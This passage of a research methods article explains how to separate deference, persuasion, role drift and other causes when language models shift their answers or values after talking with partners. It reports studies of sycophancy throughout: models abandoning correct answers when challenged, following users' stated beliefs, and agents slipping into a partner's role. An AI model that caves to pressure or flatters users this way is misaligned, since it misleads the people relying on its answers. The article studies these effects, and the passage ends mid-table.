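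Models gave up correct answers for every type of source. They followed experts, textbooks and tools more often than users, and users more often than unnamed third parties. In another test, when a user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often. Models also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%.

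Of these comparisons, the one between a user and an unnamed third party best measures deference, because neither label suggests that the speaker knows more. A professor's opinion on a chemistry question is evidence, so a model that follows it may be behaving sensibly. A professor's opinion on what makes a career worthwhile is less clearly evidence. The laboratory should therefore compare labels that differ in who is speaking but not in how much the speaker knows.

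Batra and colleagues varied a speaker's status and reliability separately. They described a peer as a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. To measure the effect, they used the adoption margin:

m = log p(peer's answer) − log p(model's own earlier answer)

Here p is the probability that the model gives a particular answer next. Raising the margin by 1 multiplies the odds of the peer's answer over the model's own by about 2.7. A separate experiment swapped the labels, so the peer's response was presented as the model's own previous answer and the model's own response as the peer's.

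| Change, with the wording of the responses kept the same | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer is a professor instead of an ordinary person | +0.08 | +0.01 | +0.79 |
| Peer has a strong record instead of a poor one | +0.56 | +0.88 | +1.91 |
| Peer's text carries the model's own label | +0.75 | +1.09 | +1.30 |
| The response labelled as the model's own moves to another position in the prompt | −0.02 | +0.02 | −0.03 |

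Status alone had almost no effect on two of the three models. A professor with a poor record influenced all three less than a peer with no description did. The models apparently responded mostly to the information about reliability in the label, which fits informational influence better than respect for rank.

Swapping the labels multiplied the odds of the peer's answer by 2.1 to 3.7. The models gave more weight to text they took to be their own, as they did with the authorship note in *Who Flips?*, so this effect is not deference to a peer. The figure also combines two changes, since the peer's text gained the model's label and the model's text lost it. This is a reason for the laboratory to keep the partner's arguments out of the focal model's own turns. If it pastes them in as notes the focal model supposedly wrote, it may find a larger effect than the partner had, and would then overestimate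 the effect of exposure to the arguments.

### Hiding the answers from the speaker

If a model agrees with someone to win their approval, it should agree less when that person cannot see its answer. Shapira and colleagues tested this by telling models either that the user would see the answer and might reply, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false belief shifted the answers by about the same amount in both conditions.

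A model that ignored the instructions would give the same result, so the researchers also asked the models who would receive the response. In another check, the models chose between an option that earned points only if the user received the response and one that always earned a fixed amount, either smaller or larger. The researchers used these checks to confirm that the models understood who the audience was and could act on it.

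The result suggests that models do not agree with users just to please them in the moment. They may still defer, because training could have made agreement a habit that no longer depends on who is watching. The instructions in both conditions also said that only factual correctness affected the score, which may have suppressed any tendency to please. The laboratory cannot give the same instruction about careers, where no answer is factually correct.

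The test still takes little work to add. The laboratory can tell the focal model in half of its runs that the partner will never see the questionnaire, and in the other half that the partner will read the answers and respond. If the benevolence score rises by 0.9 when the model is told that the partner will read the answers and by 0.6 when it is told that the partner won't, 0.3 points of the rise depend on the audience. The laboratory should run the neutral sibling under both instructions too, since any partner might have this audience effect.

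### Why an instruction against flattery is a poor control

It is difficult to isolate the effect of arguments by telling the focal model not to be sycophantic and measuring the shift that remains, because models that yield less to users also tend to yield less to good evidence. Shapira and colleagues compared how often models adopted an answer from a user and from a source described as reliable. On half of the questions, the model had first answered wrongly and the suggested answer was correct.

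| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted the reliable source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

The two models may differ only because Opus 5 is more confident in its first answers. But the two rates also moved together within a single model. Instructions against sycophancy, which mentioned only the user, also made models less willing to follow reliable sources, and this drop correlated closely with the drop in sycophancy (r = 0.87 for frontier models and 0.90 for two smaller open models, on which the researchers also tried steering internal activations).

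The researchers then looked for a shared cause inside the two open models. Using examples in which a model gave in to a user, they picked 1,000 weights out of billions and set them to zero. The models gave in to users less often and kept most of their general abilities, but they also followed reliable sources less, even when the source was right. When they repeated the selection using only examples with reliable sources, about a third of the weights were the same. Repeating the original selection with new examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the two behaviours depend on some of the same weights but not all.

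An instruction against sycophancy would therefore probably weaken the focal model's response to arguments too, and the laboratory would count that lost response as deference. A better approach is to leave the focal model alone and change the content of the partner's message. The message can state a position without giving reasons, even if the model processes positions and reasons in much the same way.

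### Removing the reasons or the conclusion

Batra and colleagues split messages from disagreeing peers into parts. A model saw the full message, only the line with the final answer, or everything except that line. The baseline was their no-partner condition, the reflection control:

effect of a version = m(version) − m(no peer responses)

On questions about values and morality, the full message raised Qwen's adoption margin by 1.97. The answer alone raised it by 0.60 and the reasons alone by 1.39, so the share of influence carried by reasons was

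1.39 / (0.60 + 1.39) = 70%

The corresponding shares were 68% for Gemma and 66% for Llama. On this evidence, most of a peer's influence on values questions comes from the text of its argument rather than from its verdict alone.

The share probably overestimates the effect of reasons alone. Deleting the last line of an argument rarely hides which side it supports, so the version with only reasons still stated or implied a position. For example, a speech about everyone who will miss you if you move abroad implies that you should turn down the promotion, even if it never says so. The 30% for the answer alone is therefore closer to a minimum for the effect of a stated position.

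But a position can also lead a model to think of reasons for it, as it did for the people in Burnstein and Vinokur's experiment. Part of the effect of a bare answer might therefore come from arguments the model supplies itself. To test whether models needed to write out such arguments, Batra and colleagues made them answer immediately after reading their peers' messages. Among models that later changed their answer in the debates, 49% to 65% already gave the new answer at this point, compared with 13% to 35% in the reflection control. Many changes therefore did not depend on reasoning the model wrote after reading the messages, although it could have worked through some reasons internally.

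This measurement is somewhat fragile. When the researchers inserted reasoning that Qwen had written for an unrelated question, the difference between debate and reflection fell from 43 percentage points to 5. Most of the fall came from the reflection control, where the share of already settled answers rose from about 22% to 48%.

Splitting a message also assumes that the effects of its parts add up to the effect of the whole. They did for Qwen on values questions, where the parts' effects of 0.60 and 1.39 sum to 1.99, close to the full message's 1.97. For Llama, the sum fell short of the full effect by 1.06 on those questions, perhaps because reasons have more effect when the reader knows what they support. For Gemma, the sum exceeded the full effect by 0.43 across the benchmark. Gemma's full effect was 5.23, and the reported 60% share for reasons implies about 2.3 for the answer alone and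 3.4 for the reasons alone. Reasons therefore contributed 3.4 when shown alone, but only 5.2 − 2.3 = 2.9 when Gemma also saw its peers' answer. Neither figure is more correct, so a study should report both.

For the careers conversation, the laboratory can edit the human-written transcripts in the same way. The version with only a position repeats that people matter more than success. The version with only reasons keeps the funeral and the brother but drops every sentence that draws a conclusion. It should make the same cuts to the neutral sibling's transcripts. Suppose it gets these results:

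| Version | Benevolence model's points | Neutral sibling's points | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Position without reasons | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Reasons without a stated position | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Here the parts add up to the full 0.3, and about a third of it comes from the stated position. If the last row had been 0.3 instead, adding the position to the reasons would have made no difference, and the laboratory could say only that deference accounted for between 0 and 0.1 points.

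The wording of the version without reasons needs particular care. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, had eight models answer multiple-choice questions and then challenged each answer with a different answer from another model. About half of the original answers were correct. The table gives the average share of answers that the models changed to the challenger's.

| Challenge in the user's turn | Answers changed |
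|---|---|
| The challenger's full reasoning, with a request to assess it | 56.1% |
| The same reasoning with half of the sentences removed | 43.3% |
| Only the challenger's answer, with a request to assess it | 24.1% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 53.8% |
| "The answer should be C." | 84.5% |

When the request was formal, more reasoning always had more effect. Yet a flat statement without reasons had more effect than a complete argument. Kim and Khashabi attribute this to casual, assertive wording. But the formal versions also asked the model to consider its own earlier analysis, while "The answer should be C" reads like a correction that the model only has to accept. Whatever the explanation, two messages that gave the same answer and no reasons differed in effect by 60 percentage points. The laboratory's version without reasons should therefore keep the tone of the full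 transcript, or its estimate of deference will mostly reflect how the editor phrased the position.

Another check is to replace good reasons with poor ones. In a sample of 319 challenges with full reasoning, Kim and Khashabi had a judge model score both arguments on a 25-point scale. On average, the challenger's argument scored 0.9 points higher than the model's own when the model changed its answer, and 2.6 points lower when it didn't. Models are therefore somewhat sensitive to argument quality. If a weak case for benevolence moved the achievement model as far as a strong one, deference would be a better explanation than persuasion.

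### A challenge or one of two options

The remaining manipulation leaves both arguments unchanged. In the challenge format, Kim and Khashabi left the model's original answer in its own turn and presented the competing argument as the user's reply. In the judging format, they put the question and both answers in one message and asked the same model to choose the more accurate answer.

| Model | Chose the other argument as a challenge | Chose it when judging | Difference in points |
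|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 36.5% | 31.7% | +4.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.2% | 26.5% | +9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 34.4% | 28.0% | +6.4 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 74.6% | 66.1% | +8.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.6% | 46.1% | −8.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.0% | 56.5% | +29.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65.1% | 40.6% | +24.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77.9% | 53.4% | +24.5 |

On average, models chose the other argument 56.1% of the time when it was presented as a challenge and 43.6% of the time when they were judging. The overall differences for DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1 mini were not statistically significant. The three Llama models were far more sensitive to the format than the others, so the laboratory has to measure this effect in its own focal model.

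The 12.5-point average difference does not isolate deference, because the judging format changes several things at once. It removes the user as the source of the challenge, but it also takes the model's original answer out of the model's own turn. The label swaps of Batra and colleagues suggest that a model gives its original answer less weight when that answer no longer appears as its own, which should make it switch more often when judging. Seven of the eight models switched less often, so a user's challenge may have a stronger effect than the difference suggests. The loss of the model's own label could also explain why GPT-4o mini switched more often when judging, although nobody has tested this.

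For values, the laboratory can put the benevolence transcript and a case for achievement in one unsigned document, ask the focal model which is more convincing, and then give it the questionnaire. It should repeat this with the neutral sibling's transcript. If the difference between the benevolence and neutral transcripts falls from 0.3 points when they are presented as a partner's turns to 0.2 in the document, 0.1 points depended on having a speaker. That would agree with the estimate from the version without reasons. Agreement between the two methods is stronger evidence than either result alone because they have different weaknesses. Removing the reasons may change the tone, while the document removes the conversation as well as the speaker and adds an opposing case.

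### Partners on both sides

A model that defers should follow its partner in either direction. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* uses this symmetry to classify models. Thirteen models discussed 38 topics, from the death penalty to the shape of the Earth, in five-turn conversations with simulated users who agreed, disagreed or were undecided. A judge then classified the model's last reply in each conversation as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or a refusal.

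| User agrees with the claim | User disagrees with it | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Model agrees | Model disagrees | Sycophantic |
| Model disagrees | Model agrees | Contrarian |
| Model agrees | Model agrees | Agreement, if the model also agrees with the undecided user |
| Model disagrees | Model disagrees | Disagreement, if the model also disagrees with the undecided user |

The full scheme has nine classes, including weaker leanings, neutrality, refusal and inconsistent answers. Models were sycophantic on a median of 50% of topics when users asked for the model's opinion, and 79% when users argued their side without asking for one. Llama 4 Maverick reached 95%, while Kimi K2 stayed at 24% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 8%. Haiku often took the side opposite the user's. Opposing the user is also a response to the speaker, but averaging over both kinds of partner would hide it.

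The symmetry test separates a response to the partner from drift and from the model's own bias, but not deference from persuasion. The users supported their side with facts, examples and international comparisons, so a model that was persuaded by the arguments on each side would also count as sycophantic. To isolate deference, the laboratory would have to combine the symmetry test with the version in which users state only a position.

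The study has some indirect evidence on this point. When a model had been neutral with an undecided user, the strongest of three simulated users persuaded it in 84% of conversations and the weakest in 77%. When the model already leaned one way and the user argued the other, the rates were 71% and 59%. The user's skill made less difference when the model was neutral, which could mean that the model deferred, or that even a mediocre argument was enough.

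The laboratory shouldn't classify a focal model from a single conversation with each partner. When the researchers repeated 148 conversations with identical settings, the judge gave the same verdict only 79% of the time.

Graded scores make better use of the same idea. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, wrote 32 prompts for each of 349 factual claims, from sceptical to convinced. They removed prompts that contained new evidence, so that an agreeable answer could not be a reasonable response to information. Pairs of judge models then estimated the probability that each prompt and each response seemed to give the claim. For every claim, the researchers fitted a line:

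logit(c) = α + β × logit(v)

Here v is the user's apparent probability, c is the model's, and logit(p) = log[p / (1 − p)]. The constant α accounts for the model's usual view of the claim, and β measures how far the model follows the user. The Pander Score is the average β multiplied by 100.

Among the leading models, scores in conversation ranged from 1 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2. At a score of 28 (β = 0.28), a model that gives a claim 50% when the user does too would move to about 65% if the user's apparent belief rose to 90%. All 18 models followed the user more when the prompts assigned a task instead of discussing the claim. GLM-5.2's score rose to 70, which would move the model in the same example from 50% to 82%. A career partner that writes "draft a letter turning down the promotion" may therefore get more deference than one that says the promotion is a mistake, even if both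 reveal the same opinion.

The laboratory could use this method with partners that express different degrees of benevolence and give no reasons. The slope would estimate how far the focal model follows a stated position. The laboratory would have to check the slope using partners' lines from more than one author, because in conversation every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on prompts written by GPT-5.4-mini than on those written by Gemini 3 Flash, a gap as large as many of the differences between models. A low slope would not prove good judgment, since a model that never changes its mind would also have one.

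### Why a lopsided result does not prove that values transferred

Compared with the neutral sibling, the benevolence partner raised the achievement model's score by 0.4 and the achievement partner lowered it by 0.2. Equal deference to both partners can produce unequal shifts because the focal model has a prior, the view it would express with a neutral partner. We therefore can't treat the smaller shift as the deference any partner can get and the extra 0.2 as evidence that the benevolence partner passed on its values.

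Suppose the laboratory uses a choice task, and the focal model picks the benevolent option 80% of the time after talking with a neutral partner. Its log-odds are log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39. Now let deference move the log-odds by exactly 1 toward whatever the partner says:

| Partner | Log-odds | Benevolent choices | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1.39 | 80% | |
| Benevolence | 2.39 | 92% | +12 points |
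| Achievement | 0.39 | 60% | −20 points |

The focal model defers equally to both partners, but the achievement partner seems to have much more influence. With the partner that the focal model already agrees with, the score starts near the top of its scale and has little room to rise. Converting the scores to log-odds removes this particular distortion.

A prior can also produce the opposite pattern. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, models were harder to persuade when they already leaned against the user's position. If the achievement model still has an underlying preference for helping others from its original training, it may be easily persuaded by a benevolence partner and resist an achievement partner. The benevolence partner would then shift it more, even if both partners were scripts with no values.

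A question with better arguments on one side has the same effect. When users asked nine large models directly about the shape of the Earth, all nine kept answering that it is roughly spherical, whichever side the user took. Their agreement with round-Earth users is not evidence that those users transmit their values better than flat-Earth users do.

The laboratory can test whether the focal model's prior explains the lopsided result by repeating the experiment with a focal model that leans the other way. If each focal model shifts more toward its own prior, the prior is the likely cause. If the benevolence partner has the larger effect on both focal models, something about that partner or its arguments matters. The versions in which partners state only a position can also help, since better arguments cannot explain a lopsided result when neither partner gives any.

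A perfectly symmetrical result would not rule out value transfer either. Partners that passed on their values would move the focal model toward benevolence in one case and toward achievement in the other, and deference would produce the same shifts. To distinguish the two, researchers can test whether a partner that states the same position without holding the value, such as a scripted one, has the same effect.

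### Taking on the partner's role

A focal model can also start to sound like its partner because it has lost track of its own role. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, studied this behaviour, which they call echoing, in more than 2,500 conversations between agents with different roles, mostly customers and sellers. In one, a model that was supposed to book a hotel room for a customer began to talk like the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted.

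Echoing occurred in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the kind of transaction. GPT-4o, for example, echoed in 58% of car sales but only 17% of supply-chain negotiations. Echoing began around the eighth turn on average, and customers did it more than sellers. Reasoning models echoed nearly as often as others (33% against 38%). Telling a customer's agent that it was not responsible for the hotel's success reduced echoing in some models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed at rates of about 64% to 73%.

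The careers conversation lasts twenty turns, long enough for the focal model to start playing its partner's role. Suppose the benevolence model plays a mentor and the focal achievement model plays a client. By turn ten, the client has started asking the mentor whether it sees enough of its friends. If the focal model takes a benevolence questionnaire at this point, it may answer as a mentor would. Its score would then rise because it is imitating its partner's role, and it might return to its own values once it resumes the client's role.

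Shekkizhar and colleagues did not measure values, so their echoing rates do not measure how often echoing would change a questionnaire score. A judge model identified echoing from the conversation and agreed with human annotators 91% of the time. Their definition of echoing covers decisions and objectives as well as language, and some echoing agents may have acted on their partner's goals. A judge of the careers conversation should therefore record separately whether the focal model speaks in the mentor's role and whether it argues for benevolence.

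Controlling for deference may not remove echoing. The Llama 3.1 models had low echoing rates (11.5% for the 8B version and 9.1% for the 70B version), while the closely related Llama 3.3 70B gave in to Kim and Khashabi's full challenges 86% of the time. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but it suggests that a model can yield easily to a challenge and still stay in its role.

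A better control is to change the roles without changing the values. The laboratory can have an achievement partner play the mentor and a benevolence partner play the client. If the focal model's benevolence score rises whenever its partner is a mentor, the role is the cause. Shekkizhar and colleagues had each agent state its role in a separate field with every reply, which reduced echoing to about 9% in the GPT and Claude Sonnet models they tested. The laboratory could add the same field for all partners. If the difference between the benevolence model and its neutral sibling then fell from 0.4 to 0.3, about 0.1 points would probably have come from the focal model slipping into the mentor's role.

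## Combining the controls in one experiment

To divide one shift among several causes, the laboratory has to run the controls side by side, with the same focal model, topics and probe. Suppose it rescales its benevolence probe to 0–100 and gets the results below. These numbers are invented and unrelated to the earlier ones on the six-point scale.

| Condition | What the achievement model gets | D(P) |
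|---|---|---|
| No partner | The same instructions and probe, with no text from anyone else | 2 |
| Neutral document | An unsigned text making the neutral sibling's points about careers | 2 |
| Identical copy | A live conversation with a second instance of itself | 5 |
| Neutral sibling | A live conversation with a partner that lacks the training toward benevolence | 6 |
| Different-values partner | A live conversation with the benevolence model | 20 |
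| Replay | The benevolence model's saved turns, one at a time | 17 |
| Human-written match as a conversation | The same points in a person's words, one turn at a time | 13 |
| Human-written match as a document | The same human text, unsigned and all at once | 9 |

### Splitting a 14-point effect

In the broad sense, value-specific influence is the benevolence model's effect minus its neutral sibling's, or 20 − 6 = 14 points. The other conditions divide those 14 points into four parts:

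| Part | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 20 − 17 | 3 |
| Model wording | 17 − 13 | 4 |
| Deference beyond ordinary conversation | (13 − 9) − (6 − 2) | 0 |
| Arguments | 9 − 2 | 7 |
| Total | 20 − 6 | 14 |

The narrow sense excludes arguments and deference, so the narrow effect is 3 + 4 = 7 points. A company deciding whether to admit the benevolence model would still count all 14 points, since choosing those arguments is part of having the value.

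Each of the averages in between (17, 13, 9 and 2) is added once and subtracted once, so the parts would add up to 14 whatever those four conditions scored. The total is therefore not evidence that the split is right.

Calculating deference to a speaker requires four conditions. The human-written match moves the focal model 13 points when presented as a partner's turns and 9 points when presented as a document, a difference of 4. The neutral sibling, which doesn't push for benevolence, also moves the model 4 points further than the neutral document does. Conversing about careers therefore seems to add 4 points whatever the partner's position. A laboratory that left out the neutral document would have only the first difference, and would wrongly report it as 4 points of deference.

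Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, show how much a missing baseline can distort a real result. They asked six open models questions from seven datasets, then inserted a few lines of text and asked again. In the last three rows below, six lines stated the same wrong answer.

| Inserted text | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
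| The wrong answer, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The wrong answer from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% |
| The wrong answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

The expert panel seems to have an effect of 69 points compared with the request to double-check. The same assertions without a speaker account for 56 of those points, which leaves 13 for the experts. Attributing the assertions to unnamed people lowered the rate.

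These lines gave no reasons, so repetition can influence a model without a speaker or an argument. In the worked example, the 7 points attributed to arguments would include any such effect. The laboratory can check for it with a document that repeats the benevolence model's position without giving reasons.

The split is calculated without the scores for no partner and the identical copy, but they help check it. The focal model moved no further with the neutral document than with no partner, so reading about careers has little effect by itself. The copy and the neutral sibling also had similar effects. If the copy had scored 12, the laboratory would have had to find out whether two achievement models amplify each other's concessions or whether the sibling leans toward achievement.

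### What the subtraction assumes

Subtracting one condition from another treats each cause as adding the same amount whatever else is present. This assumption failed for the parts of a single message in the experiments on deference, and it can also fail for whole conditions. Zheng and colleagues compared agents with and without a private brief, and with and without thirty rounds of conversation. The share of the total change attributed to conversation depends on whether the conversation or the brief is added first. The figures are summed absolute changes on the personality questionnaire.

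| Scenario | Effect of brief and conversation together | Conversation's share if the brief comes first | Conversation's share if conversation comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community grants | 0.49 | 0.92 | 1.23 |
| Workforce transition | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.38 |

Some of these conditions had only three runs, so chance may explain part of the disagreement. The worked example is also weak because it tests only one order, removing responsiveness first and then the model's wording. The reverse order is hard to test, since a live partner with human wording would have to be a person.

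An experiment with four conditions can measure how much the effect of one cause depends on another. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on questions with or without the relevant source passages, and with or without a draft answer written by a separate GPT-4o-mini agent. The draft raised accuracy by 34.3 points when the passages were missing and lowered it by 5.7 points when they were present. Its effect therefore differed by 34.3 − (−5.7) = 40 points depending on whether the model had the passages, so no single figure can describe it.

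An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. Hao and colleagues started all their conditions from the same first answer, so they could compare what each agent did with and without its peers' answers. Of 5,200 cases, 1,094 changed only when the agent saw those answers, and 581 changed only when it didn't see them. The averages therefore differ by the net 513 cases, about 10% of the total. The laboratory can make the same comparison by saving the focal model's state after the first probe and starting every condition from it.

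Each comparison should also change only one thing, but the eight conditions don't fully achieve this. The human-written match has no live response or model wording, either as a conversation or as a document. The neutral sibling has both in conversation, but its document has neither. The difference of 6 − 2 may therefore include more than the effect of conversing. If it does, the laboratory subtracts too much from deference.

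Two extra conditions fix this: a replay of the neutral sibling and a human-written version of its turns. Suppose they score 5 and 4.

| Part | With eight conditions | With ten conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 3 | (20 − 17) − (6 − 5) = 2 |
| Model wording | 4 | (17 − 13) − (5 − 4) = 3 |
| Deference | 0 | (13 − 9) − (4 − 2) = 2 |
| Arguments | 7 | 9 − 2 = 7 |

The broad effect is still 14, but the narrow effect falls from 7 to 5. The estimate for deference was zero partly because it subtracted the neutral sibling's own responsiveness and wording.

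Presenting a text as a labelled document removes both the speaker and the exchange. The fixed passage that Rahman and colleagues used kept the live chatbots' heading, so it removed only the exchange. Comparing the two would show which change matters.

Other differences are easier to miss. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) compared agents that read a feed of their peers' posts, ranked by likes, with agents that saw only the topic. The feed made the agents' wording more alike, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of reading the posts from the effect of ranking them. In Zheng and colleagues' DeepSeek runs, the conversations and the controls used different model identifiers, so a change of model could account for some of the difference. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found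 that scores for an unchanged model varied by up to about 3 percentage points between server instances. A gap of that size could be mistaken for the whole effect of responsiveness in the worked example. The laboratory should run all conditions in mixed order on the same servers.

Finally, the focal model has to interpret the probe the same way in every condition. It may answer the benevolence questions about itself after a conversation, whereas after a document it may treat them as a test of whether it understood the author. The laboratory can ask the model in each condition whose values the questions are about, and add a few questions about a value that none of the texts mention.

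Even a fixed questionnaire can miss a change if the model's settings differ. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, and asked whether it would take more resources or access than a task needed. The share of acceptable answers was 30 points lower than for a version trained only on correct advice when reasoning was off, and about 1 point lower when it was on. That change came from training, so it does not show how reasoning affects a shift after a conversation. Still, the laboratory should use the same reasoning setting and length limit in every condition, and ideally run the probe with reasoning both on and off.

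### How many conversations it takes

Suppose the change in score has a standard deviation of 12 points from one conversation to the next. For a contrast that adds and subtracts k conditions, with n independent conversations in each, the standard error is

SE = 12 × √(k / n)

Kaplan defines the smallest detectable effect as 2.8 standard errors. An experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size with a two-sided test at the 5% level. To detect an effect of d points, the laboratory therefore needs

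n = k × (2.8 × 12 / d)²

| Contrast | Conditions | Effect to detect | Conversations per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad effect | 2 | 14 points | about 12 |
| Arguments | 2 | 7 points | about 46 |
| Model wording | 2 | 4 points | about 141 |
| Responsiveness | 2 | 3 points | about 251 |
| Deference | 4 | 4 points | about 282 |

Dividing the benevolence model's influence into parts takes many more conversations than showing that the influence exists. Running all eight conditions at the size that deference requires takes 2,256 conversations, or 282 per condition. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many, so detecting a 2-point difference in deference would take about 1,129 conversations per condition.

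These figures assume that every conversation is independent, which is rarely true when several share a topic. With m conversations per topic, the number needed grows by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here ρ measures how similar results on the same topic are, from 0 (no more similar than results on different topics) to 1 (identical). Six conversations on each of 47 topics make 282 conversations. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 2, so these conversations provide only as much information as 141 independent ones.

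*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of coding models, repeated each of its 36 tasks 13 times. The design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, depending on the model and the outcome. At the upper end, 13 repeats gave barely more information than one. In the careers experiment, the laboratory should therefore add topics before it adds repeats.

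Zheng and colleagues had eight agents in each run. Counting the agents as independent would have overstated the sample size by a factor of up to 1.91, so they treated each run as one data point. The laboratory should likewise treat each conversation as one data point.

Using the same topics in every condition recovers some precision. The laboratory can calculate a contrast separately for each topic and take the standard error from the spread of those results, as *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) does for pairs of models:

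SE = standard deviation of the topic results / √(number of topics)

A topic that raises every score by 5 points then has no effect on the contrast, but a topic on which the benevolence model is unusually persuasive still adds noise.

Each conversation needs its own random seed for sampling, or repeats may be near copies. Training also uses a random seed, so a benevolence model from a single training run might be influential for reasons that another run would not reproduce. Kaplan trained some models twice on the same data and got similar drops in acceptable answers, such as 12.1 and 12.4 points. The laboratory should train at least two benevolence models and two neutral siblings before it draws conclusions about the training method.

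If a judge scores the answers, it should not know which condition they came from. Kaplan checked the judge by having two reviewers, one of them an AI assistant, label up to 60 replies without seeing the judge's labels. The reviewers agreed with the judge on 96% of the replies that took a clear position. Kaplan also compared two independent samples from each of 40 model set-ups, so the true difference within each pair was zero. On the main battery of questions, two of the 40 differences looked significant, as chance would predict. The laboratory can run the same test by splitting its neutral-sibling conversations into two batches.

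Testing four parts at the 5% level gives up to about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, offers Holm's correction for this. The smallest p-value must be below 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest below 5% divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. The library applies the correction to every comparison, including those the user might not have reported.

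A null result needs a different calculation, because a deference estimate of zero may only mean that the experiment was too small. Kaplan reports an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. With 282 independent conversations per condition, an estimate of exactly zero has a bound of 1.645 × 12 × √(4 / 282) = 2.4 points. With 50, the bound is 5.6 points, so deference could still be larger than the 4 points the laboratory was looking for. The laboratory should decide before the experiment how small an effect must be to count as negligible.

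Gong and colleagues used equivalence tests to study source labels. They gave models the same wrong draft and attributed it to a teammate, to an unverified tool or to nobody. For GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, most differences between the labels were reliably within 5 points. Kimi-K2.6 gave up so few correct answers (3 to 6 out of 70) that some of its tests were inconclusive. On a second dataset, only 8 to 15 questions qualified per model, too few to settle most comparisons.

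### A moral debate with some of the controls

Sachdeva and van Nuenen show how much a study can separate by statistics alone, and where it still needs control partners. They fitted a model to the verdicts in their debates about Reddit dilemmas:

log-odds of a verdict = the model's usual preference + the dilemma's pull + inertia + conformity

Inertia applies if the model gave the same verdict in the previous round. Conformity grows with the number of times other models have already given that verdict, with separate terms for earlier rounds and the current one. The table shows how much each term multiplies the odds of the verdict.

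| Model | Own previous verdict | Each matching verdict in earlier rounds | Each matching verdict in the current round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |

When two models answer at the same time in each round of a debate and disagree in the first, inertia makes GPT-4.1 more likely to keep its verdict in the second, and conformity makes it more likely to adopt its opponent's. Together these effects multiply its odds of keeping its verdict by 8.31 / 1.30 = 6.4, compared with 3.0 for Claude and 2.8 for Gemini. This is consistent with how rarely GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in that format.

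When the models took turns, the second to speak had no earlier verdict of its own to repeat in the first round. Nearly 90% of debates ended in agreement in that round when Claude spoke first and GPT-4.1 second, compared with 40% in the reverse order. A "before" questionnaire left in the focal model's record could shrink every D(P) by giving the model earlier answers to repeat, so the laboratory should delete it in all conditions.

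The conformity terms do not separate deference from persuasion by arguments, because every verdict came with an explanation. The fit improved when Sachdeva and van Nuenen let inertia and conformity strengthen each other, so the two effects did not simply add. The ranking of the models stayed broadly the same with this change.

Their runs without a partner show why the solo and debate prompts should match. Gemini sided with the person who posted the dilemma in about 27% of cases when it answered alone, but in 51% to 52% in the first round of a debate, before it had read anything from its opponent. Subtracting the solo verdicts from the final ones would have attributed to its opponents a change of about 25 percentage points that occurred before they could influence it. GPT-4.1 and Claude changed much less.

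The count of inherited values needs more controls. Several things other than the opponent's influence can make a model that changes its verdict seem to have taken a value from its opponent:

| Other explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The judge overlooked the value in the model's first explanation | Debates between copies, and repeated scoring without speaker names or round numbers |
| The model would have found the value by reconsidering | A second round without the opponent's message |
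| The value naturally goes with the new verdict | The same model, alone, explaining that verdict |
| The argument would have worked from any author | A human-written version of the opponent's explanation, as a turn and as a document |

The link between values and verdicts is a particular problem here. GPT-4.1 sided with the poster in most dilemmas, and when Gemini changed its verdict in debates with GPT-4.1, it most often went from blaming the poster to siding with them. Defending that verdict may require appealing to personal autonomy, whoever suggested the verdict. If Gemini cites autonomy just as often when it has to defend the same verdict without a debate partner, the debate may have changed its verdict without passing on a value.

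GPT-4.1 showed no significant inheritance from Gemini, but it changed its verdict in only six of their simultaneous debates, which is far too few to rule inheritance out. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment only once, so a second run might give different results for individual dilemmas.

### Reading the results and choosing a smaller design

"Similar" in this table means that an equivalence test has ruled out a difference large enough to matter.

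| Pattern of results | Most likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions are similar, including no partner | Drift from repeated questioning | Remove earlier answers from the record |
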